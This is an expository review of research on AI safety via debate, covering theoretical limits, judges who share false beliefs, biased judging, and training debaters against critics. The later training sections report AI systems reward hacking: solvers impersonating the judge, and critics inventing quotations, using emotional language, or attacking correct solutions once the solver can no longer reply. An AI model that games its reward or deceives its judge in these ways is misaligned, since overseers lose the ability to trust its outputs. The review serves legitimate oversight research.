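With three rounds, Bob may have a 63 in 64 chance of getting away with a false claim, so the judge learns very little from a single win. If he has to defend the claim repeatedly, his chance of winning every time falls below 1% after 293 debates, each of which needs a human judgement. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but the debaters would have to write out and check all 970,299 final claims.

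Alice always wins when she defends a true claim, provided that she can answer all the subclaims and knows a breakdown that stays within the limit. Her answer will be true whichever subclaim Bob picks. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. The guarantee is also worst-case, meaning that it holds for each question and not just on average.

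An honest challenger has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion but need not know whether any of them is true, so the protocol no longer relies on the honest debater's ability to find the flaw. It is also much less of a debate, since a challenger who picks at random is more like an auditor than an opponent. If Bob denies a true claim, he can only influence which of Alice's true answers the judge sees.

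### How many judgements a fragile argument needs

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better with the same breakdown if it treats human judgement as a black box. In such a protocol, the debaters and the judge can ask what a person would say about a claim but know nothing about how the person reaches the answer.

Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, so it is justified, and a checker reads m papers before deciding. However it chooses them, at least one of the 50 has at most an m/50 chance of being read. If that paper had not supported the assumption, the right verdict would have been the opposite. Unless the checker read that paper, it would have seen the same evidence and given the same verdict. To be right 99% of the time in both cases, it has to read at least 49 papers.

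The same reasoning applies to arguments with more levels. If every breakdown has fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a reliable checker needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> human judgements, about as many as the protocol uses to catch a false claim. For three rounds, each like the report of 50 papers, that is more than 120,000 judgements. The bound holds even if the challenger is honest, cooperates with the judge and can see the whole argument. It counts the human judgements the challenger predicts as well as those the judge asks for. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with the bound because the challenger has to check every step, even though the judge checks only one.

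Doing without the second debater doesn't remove the difficulty for arguments that a few mistakes could overturn. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. They design protocols in which a single untrusted system proves its answer to a judge. Some of these need only spot checks, provided the answer would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements changed. But they cite a proof that no such protocol works for every calculation. If the answer depends on every one of many unpredictable judgements, the judge has to check them all.

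A protocol might do better by using how the judgements arise. Chen and colleagues have a protocol that needs only one query to the source of the answers, provided the answers follow a low-degree polynomial. That could suit a database, which can be converted into this form. But Li and colleagues think the classical methods would require something like reading the code that implements human judgement, which they consider implausible.

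### True claims that stay out of reach

Suppose Alice correctly claims that a 500-clause contract contains no errors. An error in any one clause would make her claim false, so its fractional block sensitivity is 500. If the limit is 4, she loses at once. Chen and colleagues suggest making judgements more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This guards against a careless reader, but one bad clause would still make Alice's claim false.

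Alice could defend the contract in doubly-efficient debate, because both debaters can read 500 clauses. If a claim depended in the same way on more steps than they could write out, none of the three protocols would let her establish it with reasonable effort. One stable argument would be enough, even if all the others were fragile, but she has to be able to find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Li and colleagues reply that people should in any case distrust a fragile argument that rests on human judgement. They have a point, because if an argument needs 500 independent judgements and each is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are correct is under 1%. Rejecting such an argument is also the cautious choice when the judge can't tell the true ones from the false. But some claims that people badly want to check are fragile by nature. For example, a program is free of security holes only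 if every part of it is. To check code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply enough tests that no single one is decisive. Such tests can show that a program usually works, but not that it never fails.

Mathematical proofs are also fragile, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Alice's case about RSA-2048 would need such help. It is true, and a computer can confirm it almost instantly, but it depends on a few thousand multiplications all being correct. If she split it into those multiplications under a limit of 4, she would lose, and a judge who treated her loss as a refutation would conclude that RSA-2048 is prime.

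## Judges who share the false belief

Alice won the debate about Bob's eleventh prime because the judge could see that 27 is 3 times 9. If the judge had believed that 27 was prime, Alice could have correctly narrowed the dispute to Bob's one false count and still lost. A sound verdict depends on the judge being right about the final claims. Until recently, hardly anyone had tested debates in which the judge starts out believing the wrong side.

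### The judge as an oracle

Computer scientists who study debate usually model the judge as an oracle, a black box that answers small questions. In their theorems, a debate protocol that works reaches the same conclusion a person would reach by going through the whole argument and answering every small question. The theorems therefore guarantee that the result of a debate follows from the judge's answers, whether or not those answers are true.

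Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a mistake that a whole profession shared. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without evidence, that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up this belief only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Suppose Alice and Bob had debated in 1880 whether light needs a medium, with a good physicist as judge. Bob says that light is a wave and that every wave needs a medium. Alice denies the second claim, the debate narrows to it, and the judge sides with Bob. The protocol has worked as designed, and a second physicist would probably have given the same verdict.

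In the version of doubly-efficient debate that polls a sample of people, an honest debater has to predict their mistakes. If three quarters of people wrongly think that a sound study is flawed, the correct estimate is three quarters.

Adding judges helps with random errors, because a few careless readers will usually be outvoted, but systematic errors remain however many people judge. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists several sources of systematic error, including prior beliefs, limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that developers rely on human judgement at every stage of training, from choosing data to auditing the finished system, but have barely examined how that judgement works. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), humans are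 fast becoming the weakest part of oversight as AI outputs grow longer and more complex.

Splitting a question into subtasks may not remove the difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues note that existing protocols assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but in difficult research even experts will disagree about some of them. They still think splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Training adds the problem of judge hacking, because it rewards a system for whatever the judge accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained without an opponent learned to write statements such as "The judge is convinced".

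### Allowing for a few unknown errors

In 2025, researchers at AISI proposed the weaker assumption that the judge is wrong about at most a small share, ε, of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the judge's answers with any answers he likes, on up to a share ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of errors within that limit.

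Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and the judge decides whether each one does. If ε is 5% of the 99 judgements, Bob can reverse four of them. If 66 papers support the assumption, he can only reduce the count to 62, so Alice still wins. If only 50 do, a single reversal defeats her. The rule therefore protects against a few mistakes that people can't locate, but again debate can't establish true claims that depend on every judgement being right.

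The example is easy because it fixes which questions count towards the 5%. If ε is a share of all the questions people normally face, only a tiny fraction of them matter in a single debate. A reader of the proposal worried that Bob could then reverse every answer relevant to the debate and stay within his limit. The assumption would also give little protection against debaters who steer towards strange questions that people rarely face and usually get wrong. The organisers could measure ε over the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, which they can record, but they would then need evidence that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

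Bob's list of marked questions could be far too long to write down, so the proposal uses a saved copy of Bob, much as in cross-examination. For each question, the copy says whether Bob would mark it, and the organisers test the copy on a random sample to check that it doesn't mark too many. The copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, a problem the proposal doesn't solve.

Nobody can measure the judge's error rate directly on questions whose answers are unknown. For some questions, a team of experts with plenty of time could provide better answers for comparison. Another suggestion is to raise ε until debates stop making progress and then lower it slightly. That would find the highest error rate the debates can tolerate, but people's actual error rate may be higher.

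### Correcting a false belief

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct people who began with a false belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable.

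Each judge considered one of the ten topics and first answered a general question about it, such as whether anyone had ever developed supersonic aircraft. Someone who wrongly answers no is more likely to accept the false statement about policy. The judges then chose between two specific statements on their topic, read a debate in which each side spoke three times, and chose again. In the consultancy experiment, a single copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for either the true or the false statement, and the judge could question it. The researchers analysed answers from 507 people across five experiments.

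| What the judges saw | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, judges with the true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, judges with the false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.028, so a change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect). Nineteen judges switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Consultancy, in which an adviser argues without an opponent, raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 but didn't improve their accuracy.

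Before the debate, however, the judges did worse than chance, so merely weakening their confidence in the wrong answer would have moved their accuracy closer to 50%. Afterwards 53 of the 92 were right, and people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the 45 judges with the false general belief. Debate more than doubled their share of correct answers, but more than half of them (25) chose the false statement afterwards.

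Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit appeared to transfer to related questions, but their evidence is weak. After reading one debate, 58.4% of judges answered a different question on the same topic correctly, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons). The researchers point to the similar final accuracy in the two debate experiments, but the true difference could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 percentage points in either direction, so the results can't show that the benefit carried over. The questions before and after the debate were also different, and one set may have been easier.

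The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists check them. The questions were hard only because they required unfamiliar facts, so the results may not apply to the long arguments that people most need help with.

### Judges with opposing views

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. This claim is true, but someone who strongly believes in masks might get it wrong. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, citing sources, and judges could question them. The judges completed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

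Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate improved sceptics' accuracy from 62.0% to 69.0%, about as much as it improved mainstream judges' (64.2% to 71.1%). But sceptics also improved with consultancy, from 59.3% to 64.3%, so they were only 4.7 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). For mainstream judges the difference was 15.2 points, because consultancy made them less accurate.

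Much of this advantage arose because an unopposed adviser often talked judges out of correct answers. When a judge was right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge kept the correct answer in only 49% of sessions. But an opponent also makes an honest adviser less effective. Consultants arguing for the right answer corrected 75% of judges' wrong answers, while in debates judges corrected 62% of the wrong answers they had held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence and 33% of those held with high confidence.

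Before the debates, the sceptics in the study by Rahman and colleagues were nearly as accurate about the specific claims as the mainstream group, so on the whole they did not share the false belief. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, the judges with the false general belief began with only 20% of their answers correct. The Rahman study is therefore better evidence that debate works for people with different outlooks than that it can overcome a false belief on which the verdict depends. Its closest test of whether debate can overcome such a belief is the wrong answers that judges gave with high confidence, and debate left two thirds of those uncorrected.

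### When the judge is an AI system

Carro and colleagues repeated their tests with eight AI judges, all of which they considered weaker than the debaters. Without any instruction about what to believe, most of these judges already knew most of the answers. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop might be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

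The researchers imitated false beliefs by telling models to judge from the viewpoint of someone who held them. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the models may simply have been following their instructions, which were to answer from the assigned viewpoint and also to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons. An AI judge that had acquired a false belief in training might respond differently.

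Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges the beliefs and backgrounds of their human participants, but these judges did better than people and were correct 78.5% of the time after debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode the models' prior knowledge.

### Slanted arguments

A judge with no opinion about the question can still have habits that a debater can exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four of these with detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments so that they were longer, were full of professional jargon, relied on a logical fallacy, or kept returning to facts from the opening speeches.

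The 68 debates were based on four stories, and 369 people each judged one debate. Each of the four slanting techniques favoured the true accusation in half the debates that used it and the false one in the other half. Overall, slanting an argument moved verdicts towards its side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

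When the slant favoured the first speaker, 66.9% of judges chose that speaker's suspect, compared with 49.7% when it favoured the second. The 8.6 points are half that difference. In debates with no slant, 70.8% chose the first speaker's suspect, so slanting the first speaker's arguments gained nothing. However, the 70.8% is uncertain because only 72 people judged the unslanted debates.

Before showing a slanted debate to people, Liu and colleagues showed it to six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the slanted side and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed a model, and a typical slanted debate might have a smaller effect. The selected debates may be more relevant to how a trained debater would argue, since training also keeps whatever wins, but the experiment doesn't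 show that training would produce these particular tricks.

The test was also unfair to debate because the researchers rewrote only the slanted side's speeches. The opponent was still answering the original arguments and could not tell the judge that the new ones contained a fallacy or were padded out. A real opponent might reduce the effect by pointing this out. Only 30% of judges who read a slanted debate correctly named the slanted side. Those who did chose that side less often than the others (48% against 63%), but they were no better at identifying the culprit. About half the judges of unslanted debates also reported bias.

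Liu and colleagues also report a large advantage for speaking first. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, and the truthful side spoke first in the two stories that judges found easier. With four stories, the effect of speaking first is hard to separate from the difficulty of the mystery.

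One of their smaller findings concerns refutation. Among judges who explained their verdicts on slanted debates, eight had relied on an inconsistency, and only two of them chose the slanted side, compared with 119 of the other 188. Eight judges are too few to establish that looking for contradictions protects against rhetoric, because a result of 2 in 8 is compatible with an underlying rate from about 3% to 65%, which includes the 63% found among the others. All eight had read the easiest story, in which a missing boy's mother says he left his lunch at home, although it is in his locker. They all named the right culprit, and the two who chose the slanted side were the ones whose debates had the slant on the truthful side.

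### Panels of judges

To correct for one person's bad judgement, AISI's agenda suggests pooling several people's judgements, giving more weight to confident ones, and letting judges talk before they decide. Voting makes a group more reliable than its members only if the members are usually right. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges is right 65% of the time, and a majority vote of seven is right 71% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 35% and 29%.

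Carro and colleagues tested majority voting with human judges. They took 216 people who had judged debates individually in three experiments and afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised the latter figure to 65.3%. Individual judges in those experiments were right between 54% and 63% of the time after a debate, so most of the groups' improvement came from the debate rather than the vote.

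The result again depends on the judges' initial beliefs. After the debate, the majority was right 83.3% of the time in groups where most members began with the true general belief, but 41.7% of the time (44.4% with weighted votes) where most began with the false one. A panel drawn from people who share a false belief will therefore usually reach the wrong verdict, even after a debate that changes some minds.

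Judges' confidence also does not reliably indicate whether they are right. In the study by Carro and colleagues, only 28% of human judges were at least 85% sure after a debate, and they were right 75% of the time. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Weighting votes by confidence could therefore improve results on one kind of question and worsen them on another, and the organisers may not know in advance which kind they have.

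Discussion among judges has done little to improve their accuracy so far. When Carro and colleagues had small groups of people talk for up to ten minutes after a debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. For panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to agree on an answer. When they didn't have to agree, copies in the minority still changed their answers about three times as often as copies in the majority. Panels of seven that mixed different models improved with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Their members had also been given different personal backgrounds, so either kind of diversity could explain the gain.

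AI panels have a particular problem because models tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Judges can also err mostly in one direction. In 14 of 20 test conditions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, at least 70% of the judge's mistakes were wrong answers it accepted. Adding judges with the same tendency would not correct most of those mistakes.

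Choosing judges with different beliefs should help more than adding similar judges, since their mistakes are less likely to coincide. But organisers can only balance a panel on disagreements they know about. In 1880, for example, they could have invited physicists from every country in Europe and still found few who doubted the aether.

### Judges who reject the evidence

A judge may hold a false belief because nobody has shown them the evidence against it. In a debate that Carro and colleagues reproduce, the honest side argues that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The other side answers, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." That is a good argument if supersonic airliners never existed, so a judge who believes this has no reason to object. The dishonest debater can use the judge's mistake as a premise without defending it.

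The honest debater could easily answer this judge with a timetable, a photograph or a visit to the Concorde in a museum. In the experiment, however, the judges had to decide from the debate alone, without looking anything up. Judges of this debate had only one debater's word that Concorde had carried passengers and another's that no such aircraft had worked. The results across the ten topics show how often argument alone failed to correct a false belief, and evidence might have failed much less often.

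Pointing to something the judge accepts can make a large difference. One of Liu and colleagues' stories involves a stolen necklace and the marks of pointed heels in a carpet. Of the judges who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 of 34 identified the thief, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. The judges chose for themselves what to rely on, so those who noticed the marks may have been more perceptive. But the clue was available to everyone, and a debater could have made it the final claim.

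Now suppose the judge thinks that photographs of Concorde are fakes, that the timetables are forgeries and that the aircraft in the museum never flew. Whatever Alice produces becomes another claim for the judge to reject. This judge is wrong about what counts as evidence as well as about aircraft, so narrowing the debate only moves the disagreement from Concorde to the photograph, and then to whoever took it. The protocol relies on the judge to examine the evidence and rule against Bob if he wrongly rejects it, and it has no one else to do this when the judge rejects the evidence too.

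Distrusting evidence is sometimes reasonable, since photographs can be faked and published studies can be wrong. Rahman and colleagues used claims with verdicts that experts had checked against scientific papers. A sceptic who thought those papers were corrupt would reject both the debater's sources and the verdicts used to mark the answers. But the sceptics' accuracy rose after debates, so at least some must have been willing to learn from what they heard. The researchers recorded which answers people changed, but an unchanged answer could come from someone who found the evidence weak or from someone who would have rejected any evidence of that kind.

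Alice could tell these judges apart by asking, before the debate begins, what would change their minds. One judge might distrust government records but accept the logbook of a relative who flew on Concorde. Alice could then use that logbook as evidence, if it exists. If a judge can't name anything, debate is pointless, and the organisers will have to find another judge. They would need a reason to trust the new judge besides the judge's agreement with them.

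## Experiments with better-informed debaters, and training on verdicts

Debate can do little for a judge who rejects every photograph and logbook. Many experiments avoid this difficulty by giving judges exact quotations from a text, which they can trust whichever side presents them.

### Quotations from a hidden text

Several of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate these questions for one or two turns. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

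*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported more success with longer debates. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team, and they argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which was highlighted to show the judge that it was verbatim. A full round therefore revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. In 91% of debates the judge began almost undecided, so debaters rarely had to overcome a prior belief.

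The quotations matter because everything else a debater writes is only that debater's word. Suppose Alice says that the pilot in a story knew his ship was damaged, and Bob denies it. If Alice summarises the scene, Bob can summarise it differently, and a judge who hasn't read the story can't tell who is right. If she quotes "He had seen the crack before they left", Bob gains nothing by denying that the story contains this sentence. He can still claim that "he" refers to the engineer, but Alice can then quote the sentence before it. The quotation gives her a premise that doesn't depend on Bob's agreement, unlike the premises of a refutation from his own admissions.

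A genuine quotation can still mislead, because the debater chooses it. In a debate, an opponent who knows the story can supply what the quotation leaves out, but a consultancy has no opponent. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of judges' errors in consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. They attributed 46% of the errors in debates to the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence, and 33% to the judge stopping the debate too soon.

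In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters. A program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

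People who can read the story answer at least 89% of such questions correctly, so debate brought human judges close to that level. AI judges remained well below the 92.5% they reached when given the story.

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates, where it helped the side with the correct answer more, and less accurate in consultancies, where it helped dishonest advisers more. These results support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when both sides can quote. The debaters also have to be skilful. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, debate did no better than consultancy.

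Some of debate's benefit may come from finding evidence for the judge rather than from exposing bad arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy when Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judge in their 2024 tests.

### When the judge can see everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. One debater, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend a position it thinks is false. Debate is compared with a setup in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

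The researchers scored judges using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 74% of solutions were correct, a judge who accepted all of them would be right 74% of the time but score about 43 out of 100. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
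|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, though a simpler prompt for the judge halved the gain in the top row to 7.3 points. The changes in the bottom two rows are consistent with no effect.

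Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two unsuccessful pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at classifying solutions, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. The gpt-oss judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic, so adding a critic to deny a claim can make a judge less careful.

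A critic's denial is useful when it points the judge to something specific, such as an input on which a program gives the wrong output. The judge can try that input without deciding whether to trust the critic. In the successful pairings, the critic lowered judges' acceptance rate for incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and left their rejection rate for correct solutions about the same. This is useful for training because accepting an incorrect solution rewards a model for bad reasoning.

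Neither condition held in either of the unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. In a post about the same research, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues instead say that debate helps when the judge is capable enough. That can't simply mean capable of solving the problems, because the two logic judges solved only 12.5% and 28.8% of the puzzles alone and still benefited from debate, while the judges in the unsuccessful pairings solved more than half of their programming problems.

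Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who read the full debate. This is consistent with the theory that debates should narrow a dispute over many rounds, because a judge who can check the critic's opening objection has already reached a final claim, and much longer problems might need more steps.

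### Arguing for what a model does not believe

Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose its side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether a debater is less convincing when it argues against its own beliefs.

Four AI models answered 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. An answer counted as a model's belief if it stayed the same when the question was repeated and reworded. The models then debated both sides of the 145 questions on which all four were consistent, with another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

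This fits the idea that lying is a disadvantage, but there is another possible explanation. The judge chose the same side of a question in about 84% of its verdicts, regardless of which models were debating and which side each argued. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's own beliefs had a large influence. If the judge and the debaters had learned similar moral views from similar training data, a debater arguing for its own belief would often have been arguing for the judge's belief too. Its advantage would then come mostly from agreeing with the judge rather than from sincerity.

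When Carro and colleagues asked GPT-5 to compare individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debating model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence. A judge therefore can't take a polished argument as a sign that the debater believes it. Because the questions had no agreed answers, the study could not measure whether sincere debaters led the judge to the truth.

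When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's beliefs, the model often chose to defend the judge's likely view instead of its own. Letting debaters choose their side therefore doesn't guarantee that they will argue for what they believe.

### Training a solver against a critic

Most of these experiments tested debaters that had finished training, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that such training made judges more accurate, after earlier attempts had not produced a significant improvement. Each debater argued for an assigned answer to a question about a text, and the assigned answer was wrong half the time.

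*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports a test closer to the original proposal. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play two roles. As Alice, the generator, it tries to solve a competition-style mathematics problem. As Bob, the critic, it reads her solution and argues that her answer is wrong, whether or not it is. The judge, a smaller model that stays fixed during training, votes eight times on each debate. If six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

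They compared this with training Alice on the judge's votes without a critic, and with training her on the correct answers. For the debate training, they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

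The critic raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points, which is 45% of the difference between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak accuracy. They acknowledge that this figure is too high, because the calculation assumes that repeated attempts at the same problem are independent.

They consider it more important that accuracy did not fall afterwards. On a task with no answer key, developers couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and wouldn't know when to stop training. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, a clear case of reward hacking. She learned to impersonate the judge or Bob in her solutions, and did so in about 90% of them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

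With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 if verdicts match the true answers perfectly and 0 if they are no better than guesses. Slower training may account for some of the difference, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. But her accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through, so the stability probably doesn't come only from stopping training early.

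Bob also tried to fool the judge. In early tests without a word limit, his criticisms grew longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. According to the team's blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error. Even within the limits, he used bold type and capital letters to announce catastrophic flaws.

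Bob's instructions made little difference to his behaviour by the end of training. In one version, the researchers told him to put truth before winning and to confirm Alice's solution if it was correct. He often did so early in training but rarely conceded later, because he earned more reward by persuading the judge that she was wrong. But when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training on the judge's votes taught her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly.

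Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely said that she had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a chance to reply made the verdicts more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. Early tests with the normal judge found no benefit from a reply.

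### Pointing out errors and showing the truth

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether Bob could help the judge more than he did. They kept Alice fixed and trained only Bob, this time using the correct answers. When they rewarded him for classifying her answers as right or wrong, he learned to do it well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. He could tell whether Alice was right, but had trouble convincing the judge.

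They conclude that pointing out mistakes, or exploiting the judge's blind spots, is considerably easier to learn than convincing the judge of the true solution. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the reward schemes set Bob different tasks, so the results are not directly comparable. The judge's verdict may have been too hard to change, or its votes may have been too erratic for Bob to learn from.

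Still, there is good reason to expect the difference, because Bob can refute a solution by finding just one bad step. Showing what the answer is takes a series of correct steps and a judge who can follow all of them. A critic may therefore become very good at refuting claims and still be unable to establish anything in their place.

Even a correct objection may not settle whether Alice's answer is wrong. Suppose she finds the right number but skips a necessary step in her argument, and Bob correctly points out the gap. Ruling against her would be a mistake, because the judge has to decide whether her final answer is correct. Debate should spare the judge from having to solve the problem, but Kenton and colleagues note that a judge who finds a flaw in the reasoning may have to solve it independently.

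### Critics that fooled the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly believed it. In debates with a second round, the critic sometimes first agreed that a solution was correct, then attacked it in the last speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

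Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues trained a model that could already solve most of its problems and recognise mistakes, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words, to leave it something to learn. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, on which both the solver and the critic had real room to improve. They also used more capable models and updated all the parameters in training.

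A critic that already recognises most mistakes may have little left to learn except how to persuade, but neither team tested this explanation by changing only the difficulty of the problems. The length of the criticism may also be a cause, since Kenton and colleagues limited it much more strictly. Without those limits, their critic also dominated the debate, so the two experiments agree more than their main results suggest. Both experiments rewarded the critic whenever a solution was rejected, even if it was correct.

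A solver can improve even while the judge rejects more and more correct solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 4% of incorrect ones. Correct solutions still receive more reward on average. Training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that receive more reward, so the solver can still learn to produce correct solutions.

Although its votes had successfully trained the solver, the judge's verdicts would be far less useful for deciding whether a single solution was correct. If a solution started with an even chance of being correct, an acceptance would raise that chance to 71%, but a rejection would lower it only to 48%.

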